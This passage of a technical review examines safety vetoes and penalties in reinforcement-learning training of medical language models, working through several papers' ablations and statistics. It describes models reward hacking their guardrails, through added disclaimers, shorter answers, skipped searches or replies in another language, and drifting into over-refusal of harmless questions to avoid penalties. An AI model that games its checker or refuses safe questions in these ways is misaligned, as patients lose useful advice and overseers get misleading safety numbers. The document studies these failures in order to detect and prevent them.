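If brief answers that are always safe earn 0.6, the detailed style has the higher average reward despite the veto. The penalty would have to exceed 14 to reverse this, and at that level GRPO learns almost nothing about quality. A constraint that limits the violation rate to 1% handles this case more directly, because the program would keep raising the penalty for violations as long as the rate stayed at 2%.

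The other weakness of a veto is that it ignores how serious or numerous the violations are. In ClinTutor-R1, a missing formatting tag triggers the same penalty as advice that could kill someone. A developer can preserve some of these distinctions by counting violations, as Geng and colleagues do, or by setting separate penalties for different faults, as Lai and colleagues do.

### Choosing for a particular harm

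A developer can use different methods for different harms in the same model. Severe, irreversible harms, such as a fatal bleed, call for a veto. If the likely harm is mild and passes by itself, such as an upset stomach, a weighted penalty is usually enough, and it doesn't push the model to avoid the subject.

Some severe harms are a matter of degree. Warfarin carries a risk of bleeding at any dose, and a sedative that helps one patient sleep may make another fall. When clinicians must decide how much risk to accept for a benefit, a graded penalty or a constraint fits better than a veto. The developer can still add a veto for extreme cases, for example by scoring doses within the usual range and vetoing those above a known lethal level.

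The reliability of the check matters as much as the harm. A veto gives every wrongly blocked answer the worst possible reward, while a graded penalty does less damage when the check slightly overestimates the danger. In Dai and colleagues' three rounds, the cost model correctly classified 85% to 96% of answers as safe or unsafe. At the lower end of that range, about one answer in seven would be misclassified, which is too many for a veto. The developer could restrict the veto to cases that the check identifies reliably and use a weighted penalty for the rest.

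A constraint needs a reliable check too. If the guardrail wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers and the limit on flagged answers is 1%, even a model that gave only acceptable answers would exceed it. The training program would keep raising the penalty for flagged answers until the model avoided whatever triggers the false alarms, perhaps by refusing to discuss painkillers at all. The developer should first measure the false-positive rate, then either set the limit above it or improve the check.

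The starting rate of violations also affects the choice. If nearly every answer to a question is dangerous, a reward veto gives GRPO nothing to compare, whereas a graded penalty still distinguishes the less dangerous answers. A developer could begin with the graded penalty and switch to a veto once most groups contain a safe answer. If violations are very rare, a constraint is hard to apply. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 500 answers will contain no violations about 60% of the time, so one batch isn't enough to tell whether the model is within its limit. A veto can act on a single violation without an estimate of the rate, but the developer has to include enough risky prompts in training for some violations to occur.

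## Judging whether the veto made the model safer

A model trained with a veto may be safer for other reasons, such as better criteria, a better judge or riskier training questions. To find out what the veto contributed, the developer has to retrain the model without it, leave everything else unchanged and compare the two versions. Researchers call this an ablation. Lai and colleagues and Song and colleagues both ran one, but the one by Lai and colleagues involved too few violations to be conclusive.

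### What ProMedical's headline gains measure

Geng and colleagues write in the abstract of *ProMedical* that GRPO training improved Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance. These numbers match the paper's comparison of judges, in which each model picks the better of two answers written by other models, although most readers would take them as results for the model that answers patients. The untrained Qwen3-8B picks correctly 64.30% of the time overall, and the reward model built on it 86.55%, a gap of 22.25 percentage points. On the safety pairs, the same two models score 65.64% and 87.39%, a gap of 21.75 points.

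The figures are therefore percentage points (the relative increases would be 35% and 33%), and they almost certainly describe the judge that supplied the training reward. A better judge should help training, but its accuracy doesn't measure how many dangerous answers the trained model gives.

The two gains also overlap because the overall comparison counts veto violations first, so a judge that gets safety wrong usually gets the overall order wrong too. GPT-5, for example, picks the better answer on ordinary criteria 92.06% of the time but scores 76.42% overall, just below its 77.39% on safety.

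Geng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions, using 10,000 prompts kept out of the reward model's training data. The resulting model outscored versions trained with other reward signals, both on their own benchmark and on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. But the reward signals differ in several ways besides the veto, including the criteria and the bonuses. Geng and colleagues attribute the high scores on their own benchmark to the bonuses.

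Labeling each criterion separately seems to help by itself. In a separate test on a public set of medical preferences, training on one label per criterion instead of one per pair of answers raised the score from 81.94 to 83.60, with the same rubrics used for both. To measure how much the veto contributes, a developer could train the answering model twice with the same rubrics and reward model, once with the veto and once with the veto criteria treated as ordinary weighted criteria.

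### Four violations against nine

Lai and colleagues retrained their doctor model with a plain weighted sum in place of the veto, a comparison missing from Geng and colleagues' headline figures. They also trained two versions with other parts of the reward removed. They then tested these three versions and the original on 500 HealthBench cases.

| Training reward | Safety violations | Emergency-referral score | Communication score |
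|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward with veto | 0.80% | 54.44 | 47.16 |
| No veto | 1.80% | 52.72 | 46.86 |
| No weight on empathy and humility | 1.00% | 54.31 | 39.40 |
| Reward for the final diagnosis only | 1.80% | 52.21 | 39.05 |

The version with the veto had four violations in 500 cases (0.80%), and the version without it had nine (1.80%). If the veto made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 26% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 points in favour of the version without the veto to 2.4 points in favour of the version with it.

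Both models answered the same cases, so comparing them case by case could be more precise, but not enough to show that the veto had an effect. In the most favourable scenario, the other model also produced violations in all four cases where the model with the veto did. The two models would then differ on only five cases, and if the veto had no effect, all five would favour the same model one time in 16. The result is consistent with the veto halving the violation rate, but also with it having no effect.

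(In a later passage, Lai and colleagues write that the veto reduced unsafe responses by 125%. No rate can fall by more than 100%. Removing the veto raised the rate by 125%, and adding it lowered the rate by 56%.)

The emergency-referral score is no more decisive. It fell by 1.72 points out of 100 without the veto, but emergency referrals are only one of the benchmark's seven themes. If they make up about 70 of the 500 cases, and scores vary between cases with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. The paper also reports two different emergency-referral scores for the version trained only on diagnosis, 52.21 in this ablation and 51.21 in the main results. That gap is more than half as large as the supposed effect of the veto.

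Two other rows in the paper have identical scores in all 13 columns. One describes a model trained with PPO instead of GRPO, and the other describes a model that retrieves past examples by similarity alone. They may be the same model under two names, or one row may be a copying error.

### What counted as a violation

In this ablation, a violation is a response that gets a negative safety score from what Lai and colleagues call "our evaluator". They don't name the model there, but a negative score also triggered the veto in training, where the judge was another copy of Qwen3-8B. If the same judge scored the test, the result mainly shows that the model learned to avoid its negative scores. The veto penalised those scores in training, so violations should fall whether or not patients would be any safer.

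An outside check of this judge gives limited reassurance. Two physicians and GPT-4.1 scored 40 cases that the training judge had also scored. The training judge's rank correlation was about 0.24 with the physicians and about 0.52 with GPT-4.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The published failures also show that a response can count as a "violation" without injuring the patient. In one, a patient has had bronchitis for a month and mentions over-the-counter medicines without naming them. The model asks whether steam has helped and whether the patient's chest feels tight. The judge gives the response −2 for safety because the model didn't ask which medicines the patient takes. The omission is real, but the model could still ask in its next turn.

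In the other, a patient with a slipped disc still has severe pain despite taking ibuprofen and etodolac. The model suggests seeing a specialist about steroid injections and asks about numbness and weakness in the legs. The judge gives it −3 for not asking about bladder or bowel problems, which can signal pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine and need emergency treatment. This omission is more serious, but the judge's critique doesn't mention that ibuprofen and etodolac are both anti-inflammatory painkillers, which patients shouldn't normally take together because of the added risk of stomach bleeding. A count of violations from this judge could therefore include harmless turns and miss dangerous ones.

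### Switching the veto on in four settings

T²-GRPO reduced catastrophic violations by 72.4%, from 7.6% of test conversations to 2.1%. The baseline was a model trained with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately before adding them up. The baseline's training already included a safety score, but it was one of five rewards, so good performance on the others could outweigh a violation.

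T²-GRPO differs from this baseline in three ways. It ranks the rewards instead of standardising them, it gives separate credit for each turn, and it has the veto. Song and colleagues trained every combination of the three, so the veto can be switched on and off in four settings:

| Other changes to the baseline | Violations without veto | Violations with veto | Care quality without veto | Care quality with veto |
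|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ranking | 7.4% | 2.4% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Turn rewards | 7.1% | 2.2% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ranking and turn rewards | 6.8% | 2.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The veto lowers the violation rate by 4.7 to 5.0 points in every row, a relative reduction of 63% to 69%. Without the veto, the other two changes together lower it by only 0.8 points. So nearly all of the headline reduction comes from the veto, and this is the best evidence in the three papers that a training veto works.

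These results are also less likely to be due to chance. Each version held ten conversations on each of 200 test scenarios, or 2,000 per training run. If all the conversations were independent, the 95% interval for the 4.7-point difference in the last row would run from about 3.4 to 6.0 points. But conversations about the same scenario resemble each other. In the worst case, all ten turn out alike and the test is equivalent to only 200 independent conversations, which widens the interval to between 0.7 and 8.7 points, still excluding zero.

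Training runs also vary by chance. Song and colleagues used three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, but they don't report how much the results differed between seeds. The four rows agree closely, so it's unlikely that one lucky run explains the effect.

The veto's contribution looks smaller when compared with the total improvement from training. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, committed a violation in 22.4% of conversations. Training it to imitate good caregivers reduced this to 14.1%, and GDPO with its ordinary safety score reduced it to 7.6%. About 15 points of the 20-point reduction therefore came before the veto was added.

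The ablation doesn't show whether the veto's all-or-nothing form matters or only its strength. GDPO standardises the safety score to the same spread as the other four rewards, whereas the veto overrides them with a fixed −16. Giving the safety score, say, five times its usual weight might have achieved much of the same reduction, but Song and colleagues didn't test this.

The veto's effect on usefulness is also uncertain. Adding the veto alone lowered care quality from 0.74 to 0.72, which Song and colleagues attribute to a more cautious caregiver. Without knowing the spread between seeds, we can't rule out that the difference is due to chance. In the last two rows, the veto did not measurably lower care quality, perhaps because the turn rewards taught the model how to calm a patient safely.

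### What the second judge and the human raters add

The judge used to train the caregiver came from the Qwen family, like the caregiver. For the final test, Song and colleagues report using Claude Opus 4.7, from a different developer, so the caregiver can't have scored well merely by learning what the training judge scored highly. It is less clear whether Opus also measured the violation rate. They count four Opus calls per conversation, but the paper has four prompts for care and dialogue quality and a fifth for safety. A reviewer should ask which model they used for the safety prompt.

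A different judge would still have applied the same four conditions as the training judge. If those conditions leave out a kind of harm, such as ignoring a patient's chest pain, both judges will miss it. Using a judge from another model family guards against one model's quirks but doesn't test whether the conditions themselves are adequate.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Qwen training judge disagreed on only 47 of 2,000 conversations, all from the finished caregiver. Song and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 for the two judges. These figures are hard to reconcile with a violation rate of 2.1%. If each judge had flagged about 2.1% of the conversations, or 42 of them, 47 disagreements would give a kappa of only about 0.43. A kappa of 0.87 requires each judge to have flagged about 10%. Either these two judges are far stricter than the one used for the main results, or one of the published numbers is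 wrong.

DeepSeek scored only the finished model, so its scores don't show whether it would also have found a difference between the versions with and without the veto. Having it score both versions would be a more useful check, because two judges can disagree about the level of danger and still agree that the veto lowers it.

Human raters preferred the finished caregiver model to the models it was compared with. Six caregivers and four domain experts judged 400 pairs of written responses, with three raters for each pair. Their majority verdict matched the one derived from the automatic care-quality scores in 81.3% of pairs and favoured the opposite response in 6%. But their preference can't confirm the fall in violations, because they compared quality of care and did not label violations. They sometimes disagreed with the automatic scores because they preferred a more natural reply to one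 with stricter "safety discipline".

### What nobody measured

None of these results comes from real patients acting on advice. Song and colleagues used a simulated patient, while the other two teams relied mainly on benchmark questions and simulated dialogues. Human annotators rated the dementia simulation 4.32 out of 5 for realism, so it is a reasonable training environment. But a simulated patient taking a second dose doesn't show whether a real patient would have taken it or been harmed by it.

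In both ablations, physicians did not count dangerous answers with and without the veto. Two physicians rated the safety of Lai and colleagues' finished model at 4.20 out of 5, against 3.89 for GPT-5, but that comparison left out the version without the veto. The ablation tables also have no column for refusals or for answers that only say "ask your doctor", so a reader can't tell whether the model learned to give safe advice or just to give less advice.

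### The experiment to run

A builder can fill most of these gaps without putting any patient at risk. The experiment needs at least two versions of the model, one trained with the veto and one trained with the same safety verdict as an ordinary weighted criterion in the reward. A third version with a much heavier weight on safety would show whether the veto does anything that a strong penalty can't. All versions should start from the same model and use the same prompts, guardrail, group size and number of updates. The builder should fix the rule for choosing the final checkpoint in advance, so that nobody picks the safest-looking one from each run.

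Each version needs several training runs. The builder should pair the runs by seed so that both runs in a pair use the prompts in the same order, although their answers will diverge after the first updates. If the veto had no effect, the same version would score as safer in all six of six pairs only about 3% of the time. Six pairs are practical for a small model. One of Song and colleagues' runs took about 3.3 hours on 16 GPUs, so twelve would take about 40 hours on the same machines.

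The number of test questions depends on how rare violations are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version has to answer about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent questions. For Lai and colleagues' rates of 1.8% and 0.8%, this is about 2,000, four times as many as they used. For Song and colleagues' rates of 6.8% and 2.1%, it is about 300. Risky questions therefore make the test cheaper, but the builder should add ordinary ones to see whether the model has become evasive. Asking the same question ten times doesn't replace asking ten different questions.

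The release guardrail should be off during this test. Otherwise it will block dangerous answers from both versions and hide the difference that training made. A second test with the guardrail on can show how much the training veto adds when patients are also protected at release.

The judge should come from a different model family than the training guardrail and apply criteria from clinicians who didn't write the training criteria. The builder should hide from the judge which version of the model wrote each answer, and should also report the training guardrail's verdicts. If the violation rate falls by half according to the guardrail but hardly changes according to the independent judge, the model has probably learned to produce violations that the guardrail doesn't detect.

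Physicians should then read every flagged answer, with the versions mixed together and unlabelled, and grade how serious the likely harm is. They should also read a random sample of unflagged answers. Suppose each version answers 2,000 questions, and the judge flags 60 answers without the veto and 30 with it. The physicians confirm 40 and 21 of these as dangerous. They also read 400 unflagged answers from each version and find two dangerous ones in each sample, which implies about 10 among all of that version's unflagged answers. The totals are then about 50 without the veto and 31 with it. By this estimate, the veto reduced dangerous answers by 38%, while flagged answers fell by 50%.

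The estimate of 10 missed answers is rough, since finding two in 400 is consistent with a true total of about 1 to 35. Physicians can narrow this range by reading more of the answers that the judge scored just below its threshold, where missed harms are more likely, and fewer of those it scored as plainly safe. The builder then has to weight the two groups by their true sizes when estimating the total.

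For each version of the model, the builder should report safety and usefulness in the same table, giving the share of answers that are dangerous, the share that are evasive (they refuse or only refer the patient elsewhere), and the share that are both safe and useful. Suppose that 4% of answers are dangerous and 6% evasive without the veto, compared with 3.5% and 20% with it. Among the answers that give real advice, 4.3% are dangerous without the veto (4 in 94) and 4.4% with it (3.5 in 80). In this example, the share of dangerous answers falls only because the model gives advice to fewer patients, and that advice is no safer than before.

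## Finding and fixing what goes wrong in training

A guardrail's veto can fail during training even when the logs look good. The average reward rises and vetoes become less frequent when the model learns to give safer answers, but this also happens when it stops giving advice or finds wording that the guardrail misses. To tell these cases apart, developers should run the same tests at every checkpoint. They should measure how many questions the model declines from a fixed set of harmless ones, and whether the guardrail still catches a fixed set of answers that clinicians have labeled dangerous. They should also screen the model's new answers for danger with a second check that isn't used in training.

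| What has happened | Answers vetoed | Harmless questions declined | Known dangerous answers caught | Danger found by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has become safer | Falls | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| The model has become evasive | Falls | Rises | Steady | Falls |
| The guardrail isn't working | Near zero from the start | Steady | Few | Steady |
| The model gets past the guardrail | Falls | Steady | Steady | Falls little or not at all |

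None of these numbers would reveal a decline on rare emergencies, which need a test set of their own.

### When declining becomes the safe bet

Most guardrails have nothing to veto in an answer that gives no advice. Suppose detailed advice gets a reward of 0.8, "ask your doctor" gets 0.5, and a veto sets the reward to −1. If the guardrail vetoes 20% of the detailed answers to a question, rightly or wrongly, those answers get 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44 on average, which is less than the 0.5 for declining. Above a veto rate of about 17%, training pushes the model towards over-refusal, which means declining questions that it could answer safely.

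Shorter answers can be an early sign that a model is avoiding the veto, before it starts to decline questions outright. If each statement in an answer has an independent 2% chance of triggering the veto, an answer with three statements has a 6% risk and one with 15 has a 26% risk, so the model may gradually learn to say less.

The simplest remedy is to lower the reward for declining. If a needless "ask your doctor" received a reward of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the break-even veto rate would rise to 39%. The training set also needs questions that deserve a plain answer, such as one about ibuprofen from a healthy patient who takes no other drugs, so that the model is often rewarded more for a useful answer than for an evasive one.

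A small gap in the training data can cause over-refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early OpenAI model that refused every safe request in the test set and got a "perfect" score on safety. The researchers traced the problem to the human rankings used to train its reward model. For requests that deserved an answer, only a third of the comparisons included a refusal that people had ranked low, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These comparisons made up 1% of its training data. The researchers added a low-ranked refusal to every such comparison, and the next model no longer refused everything.

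Their longer-term solution was to add explicit rules about refusals to the reward. A language model estimates whether short statements about an answer are true, for example that it refuses the request or that it criticizes the user. The total reward is the ordinary helpfulness reward plus a weighted sum of these estimates. The rules rank a refusal as unacceptable if the request deserves an answer.

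In a human evaluation, the model trained with these rules avoided over-refusal on 97.0% of the requests it should have answered, compared with 84.7% for a model trained on the corrected human rankings. But it avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time, versus 100% for the other model. A medical developer may not want that tradeoff, and could avoid it by using rules like these against needless refusals and keeping a separate veto for dangerous advice.

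### How a safety score can reward refusal

A medical model can become much more evasive in a single round of training. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained four models on CARES-18K, a set of more than 18,000 synthetic medical prompts graded from harmless to severely harmful. They used KTO and DPO rather than GRPO. KTO learns directly from answers marked as good or bad, and DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

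After one cycle, the safety score of Meditron-8B, a model with extra medical training, rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but its rate of wrong refusals on harmless prompts also rose, from 0.17 to 0.79. This rate includes cautious answers that stop short of refusing. The safety scores of the other three models rose by 0.04 to 0.08.

The safety score makes this look better than it is. It gives full marks for refusing any harmful prompt, and only about a quarter of the prompts are harmless. A program that refused everything would score about 0.75, more than any of the four models before training and more than three of them after one cycle. It would also get an F1 of about 0.86 for detecting harmful prompts, as high as two of the trained models.

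Nghiem and colleagues also choose between checkpoints using a combined measure that puts 60% of the weight on the safety score and 40% on avoiding wrong refusals. Meditron-8B got worse by this measure, falling from 0.67 to 0.57. Before using any measure to judge progress, a developer should work out what a model that always declines would score on it.

The harmful prompts in CARES-18K are mostly requests for help with wrongdoing, such as falsifying patient records. A model can learn to refuse these without learning anything about drug interactions, so the exact rates measured on this dataset may not carry over to a veto on dangerous advice.

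The judge also affected how often the models refused. In later experiments, Nghiem and colleagues used the small model Llama-3B to judge two of the other models. The original Llama-3B reported more wrong refusals than their reference judge, GPT-4o-mini, and models trained with it wrongly refused less often. A version trained to copy GPT-4o-mini's labels reported too few, and models trained with it wrongly refused more often. This makes sense because a refusal that isn't flagged goes unpunished. The copy had matched 86% of GPT-4o-mini's labels in a test, so good overall agreement didn't rule out a bias on wrong refusals.

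When Meditron-8B judged its own answers, it underestimated how strict it was becoming. The refusal rate in the training log should therefore come from a judge that doesn't supply the reward. Nghiem and colleagues suggest stopping training when the gains become small, but Meditron-8B's safety score was still rising fast, so a limit on wrong refusals, set before training, would have caught its problem sooner.

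### Paying only for the right reason

A model that refuses because it has recognized a danger is more useful than one that refuses by habit, but a guardrail that checks only the answer may treat them the same. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) makes the model write a short plan before each answer. The plan, which users don't see, labels the request as benign, a jailbreak (an attempt to get harmful content) or an attempt to extract confidential instructions. It also records whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect.

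During GRPO training, the main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the answer. A safe answer earns +2 if the plan is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. An unsafe answer after a correct plan earns −2. A refusal therefore earns a high reward only if the model has identified the right threat.

They compared this reward with two alternatives on the same 3-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Harmless requests refused | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
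|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no plan | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Plan and answer scores added up | 11.0% | 24.0% |
| Answer reward depends on the plan | 2.0% | 11.6% |

The last two rows use the same model, data and component scores, so the comparison is good evidence that making the reward conditional reduces over-refusal. The figures in the last row are averages over three training runs. None of the prompts tests medical advice.

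The formula has a flaw that medical developers shouldn't copy. If the plan is wrong, an unsafe answer scores 0 and a safe one scores −0.5, so this part of the reward is higher for the unsafe answer. Other terms in the full reward favor safe answers and may correct this, depending on their weights. A simpler formula would give every unsafe answer the lowest reward and use the plan only to rank the safe ones.

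For the warfarin question, a correct plan would name the drug interaction and the risk of bleeding. "Ask your doctor" would earn little reward if the model hadn't identified the warfarin. Labeling is difficult because a medical training set needs the right danger for each question, whereas Jampani and colleagues need only three threat labels. An interaction table can supply many of these labels, but clinicians would have to write the rest.

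The plans also help diagnose over-refusal. If the model names a danger in its plan and then declines a harmless question, it has misread the question and needs more examples of similar harmless ones. If the model correctly writes in its plan that there is no danger but declines anyway, the reward for declining is probably too high.

### A check that gives no signal

Some guardrails do well on a test set and then give almost every answer in training the same verdict. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, ran into this with a model that searches medical literature before answering. A checker splits each answer into separate claims and decides whether the retrieved evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. The GRPO reward is

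$$R = r_{\text{base}} \times (1 + \phi) + P,$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ measures how well the answer matches a reference, and $P$ is a penalty for bad formatting or very short answers. The checker controls $\phi$, an average over the claims. A supported claim counts +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence.

One of Ji and colleagues' four checkers used the probabilities that a medical language model assigned to the possible labels. It labeled 97–99% of claims neutral, so $\phi$ was close to zero for every answer and the checker had no influence on training. They describe this as a gradient of zero, but only the checker's contribution disappeared. The model being trained still learned from the other terms, and the similarity of its answers to the references rose from 0.538 to 0.599 on a standard measure, so that score would not have revealed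 the problem with the checker.

The largest single cause found was a length limit. The system cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, which left the checker with one or two sentences. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of claims the checker marked as supported from 0% to 35.7%. Also splitting the answers into cleaner claims raised this only to 37.5%, and replacing the scoring model as well brought it to between 65.6% and 77.5%. Without any of these repairs, a small classifier trained on medical examples gave varied verdicts, marking 54.0% of claims as supported.

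The same mistake could disable a veto. If the program cuts off the patient's record before the line that lists warfarin, the guardrail has no basis for vetoing ibuprofen. The log would then show almost no vetoes, and the model would look safe. A guardrail that vetoes everything is easier to notice, because under ordinary GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same penalty.

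Before training, the developer should run the guardrail on a few hundred of the starting model's own answers and compare its verdicts with those of physicians. If the physicians find that 10% are dangerous and the guardrail flags 0.2%, something is wrong, even if the guardrail did well on a benchmark. During training, the program should regularly send known dangerous answers through the guardrail, using the same code and length limits as for new answers. Testing the guardrail separately would miss a fault in the code that prepares its input.

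The developer also has to repeat the first test after changing the model. The same classifier marked 54.0% of claims as supported for one model and 85.3% for another. Ji and colleagues conclude that the signal's strength depends on the combination of checker and model, although they base this on a single swap.

### Better scores for the same advice

A model can also learn wording that changes the judge's verdict without changing the advice. For example, a judge might give the warm yes to the warfarin question a danger score of 0.6, but only 0.4 when the answer ends with "always consult a healthcare professional". With a veto at 0.5, the longer answer passes and earns a good reward, so training makes such endings more common, even though the answer still tells the patient that taking the ibuprofen is fine.

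The disclaimer trick is hypothetical, but Ji and colleagues documented a series of real shortcuts when they used GPT-4o-mini as the checker. First, the average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters, because making fewer claims gave the checker fewer to contradict. In their example, the model answered a question about prion disease with one short sentence, and the checker marked its only claim as supported.

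A penalty for very short answers brought the average answer length back up to 216 characters, but the model then stopped searching the literature in 98% of cases. A small bonus for searching fixed that but shortened the answers again, to 141 characters. When the researchers also limited the number of searches and turns, the model began to answer in Chinese, which the checker's English-only prompt wasn't designed for. An instruction to respond in English fixed this.

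Ji and colleagues recommend the small classifier instead, because training with it didn't produce this series of shortcuts. The evidence for this recommendation is thin, since they trained each configuration only once. The two checkers also led to answers of almost equal quality (0.600 and 0.591). Their account shows more clearly that fixing one shortcut can open another or bring back an old one. After each change to the reward, developers should therefore recheck all the earlier signs, including answer length, language, number of searches and the frequency of stock phrases.

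To test whether disclaimers get dangerous answers past the guardrail, the developer can add common disclaimers to answers known to be dangerous and see whether the guardrail still vetoes them. The developer can also remove the disclaimers from the model's new answers and have the guardrail judge them again. If many verdicts change, the developer should revise the criterion to state that a disclaimer doesn't excuse dangerous advice, and add the test answers to the guardrail's training data or instructions. The model's training should then restart from a checkpoint saved before disclaimers became common, because the later model has already learned to use them to avoid vetoes.

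These tests find only the tricks that someone has thought of, so people also have to read what the model writes. The best answers to read are those with the highest rewards, because a successful exploit would end up there. A clinician who reads 50 of these answers a day has a 92% chance of seeing an exploit that affects 5% of them, but only a 39% chance if it affects 1%. Reading for several days improves the odds of seeing a rarer exploit, provided that it persists.

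Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's scores are only a proxy for human expertise. If a turn that exploited the judge got into their repository of high-reward turns, it could also serve as an example in many later conversations, even before training had made such exploits common.

### Blind spots that training leaves behind

As training removes the dangerous answers that the guardrail catches, the ones it misses make up a larger share of those that remain. In a hypothetical example, the guardrail catches 90 of 100 dangerous answers, and training removes 80 of those 90 and none of the other 10. The unchanged guardrail now catches only 10 of the 20 dangerous answers that remain, so its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 50%. Vetoes have fallen by 89%, which is more than the 80% fall in dangerous answers.

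Training can also make the dangerous answers that the guardrail misses more common. For example, in a group of four answers to the warfarin question, the guardrail might veto "yes, ibuprofen is fine" but miss "take whatever you normally take for your knee". If the rewards are −1.0 for the vetoed answer, 0.8 for the missed one, 0.7 for the explained no and 0.5 for "ask your doctor", the missed answer has the highest advantage in the group, at +0.75, compared with +0.62 for the explained no. The update then discourages the vetoed answer but reinforces the missed one more than any other.

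The developer can't detect this from the training log, because every number in it depends on the guardrail that misses these answers. A second check can catch them if it makes different mistakes. For example, suppose the second check catches only 80 of the original 100 dangerous answers, fewer than the guardrail used in training. If its misses are unrelated to the guardrail's, it would catch about 16 of the remaining 20, while the guardrail would catch 10. The developer should therefore keep a separate check for testing and release, even if it is somewhat less accurate on the original test set.

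*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) applies this principle to models that write checklists for verifying X-ray reports. Three checkers evaluate the trained model's outputs: the one used in training, a medical model from another family, and a set of fixed rules with no language model. All three use the same saved checklists, so any difference in their results comes from the checkers. The study treats none of them as a gold standard. For a medical veto, physicians should read the answers on which the checkers disagree.

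The second check stays independent only while it has no influence on training. If the developer adds its verdicts to the reward, the model will learn to avoid the dangerous answers the check catches, and the ones it misses will build up too. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by its verdicts has a similar but weaker effect. When the second check finds a new kind of dangerous answer, the developer can have clinicians write examples of that kind to train the first guardrail, without passing on the second check's scores.

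### Rare emergencies

The average reward can rise while the model gets worse at the cases where mistakes are most serious. Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical model on simulated patients with chest or abdominal symptoms in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. The model asks about findings one at a time and then chooses an action, such as admitting the patient or starting emergency treatment. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question.

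Training with GRPO on this final reward alone raised the average value on held-out cases from 0.251 to 0.285 over three training runs, but on high-risk cases the value fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The model also asked fewer questions, 1.82 per case instead of 2.5, although the best possible strategy asks about 3.9. Each question subtracts 0.03 from the value, so asking fewer accounts for about 0.020 of the 0.034 gain, more than half.

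In one simulated emergency, the trained model most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, which earned a reward of 0.17. The best strategy, which is to check four findings and start emergency treatment, earns 0.83.

Only two of the 60 held-out cases were high-risk, so the fall on emergencies may reflect those two patients more than emergencies in general. Murphy and Saenz call the result illustrative. A second task, about medication refills, had seven high-risk cases and showed the same pattern in a single training run. The average rose from 0.318 to 0.431, while the value on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The problem is hard to see in the average because there are so few high-risk cases. With two emergencies in 60 cases, a fall of 0.062 on those two lowers the overall average by just 0.002.

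Neither experiment included a veto, so they can't show whether one would have helped. A veto on missed emergencies would penalize the worst mistakes more heavily, but in ordinary GRPO it couldn't make up for how rare emergencies are. The formula limits how negative an advantage can be, so even a very harsh penalty gives a group about an emergency little more influence than a group about a minor complaint. If high-risk patients made up 3% to 7% of the 300 training cases, as they did in the test sets for this task, training included only about 10 to 21 of them. The developer should make emergencies a larger share of the training cases than they will be in use.

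The veto would also have to cover how the model reached its decision. If it applied only to the final action, a lucky guess after one question would pass. A better rule would veto any decision made before the model had asked about the relevant warning signs. If missing an emergency were the only fault that triggered the veto, the model could avoid it by sending everyone to hospital, so the reward and the tests also have to count needless escalations.

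Murphy and Saenz also tried adding a small reward for each question that reduces the uncertainty about the patient's condition. On the diagnostic task, this raised the average to 0.313 and kept the value on the two high-risk cases at 0.157, close to where it started. On a task about blood-thinner doses, where the best strategy is to ask roughly three questions, the model asked 1.24 questions per case when the extra reward had a weight of 0.03, 2.67 when it was 0.1 and 4.10 when it was 0.2. A developer can use the number of questions to tune the weight, but should also check that the model is asking the right ones.

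Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an action that the model never tries. When Murphy and Saenz removed all high-risk examples from the imitation training that came before it, the model never chose emergency treatment. With 30% of those examples left in, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts, but reinforcement learning still didn't reliably fix the weakness. Before starting reinforcement learning, the developer should sample several answers to each type of emergency and add worked examples for any type where none of the answers is right.

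Because a patient gets only one answer, the log should show the success rate on emergencies over all sampled answers, separately from the overall average. Counting a case as solved when at least one of several attempts succeeds can hide a decline. In the refill task, the trained model still found a near-optimal solution to every high-risk case at least once in 12 attempts, even though its average value on those cases had collapsed.

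## Screening answers before patients see them

A model trained with a veto still gives some dangerous answers, and instructions in the prompt don't reliably prevent them. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models that helped patients carry out a prescribed procedure. The prompt told the models not to guess at the patient's condition and not to move on before the patient had finished the current step. On average, 47.5% of their answers still contained at least one error. Many of those errors may have been harmless, but if a rule has to hold every time, something has to check the finished answer.

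### One answer through CareGuardAI

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the paper's main example, a patient writes that she is six months pregnant and asks whether she can take aspirin.

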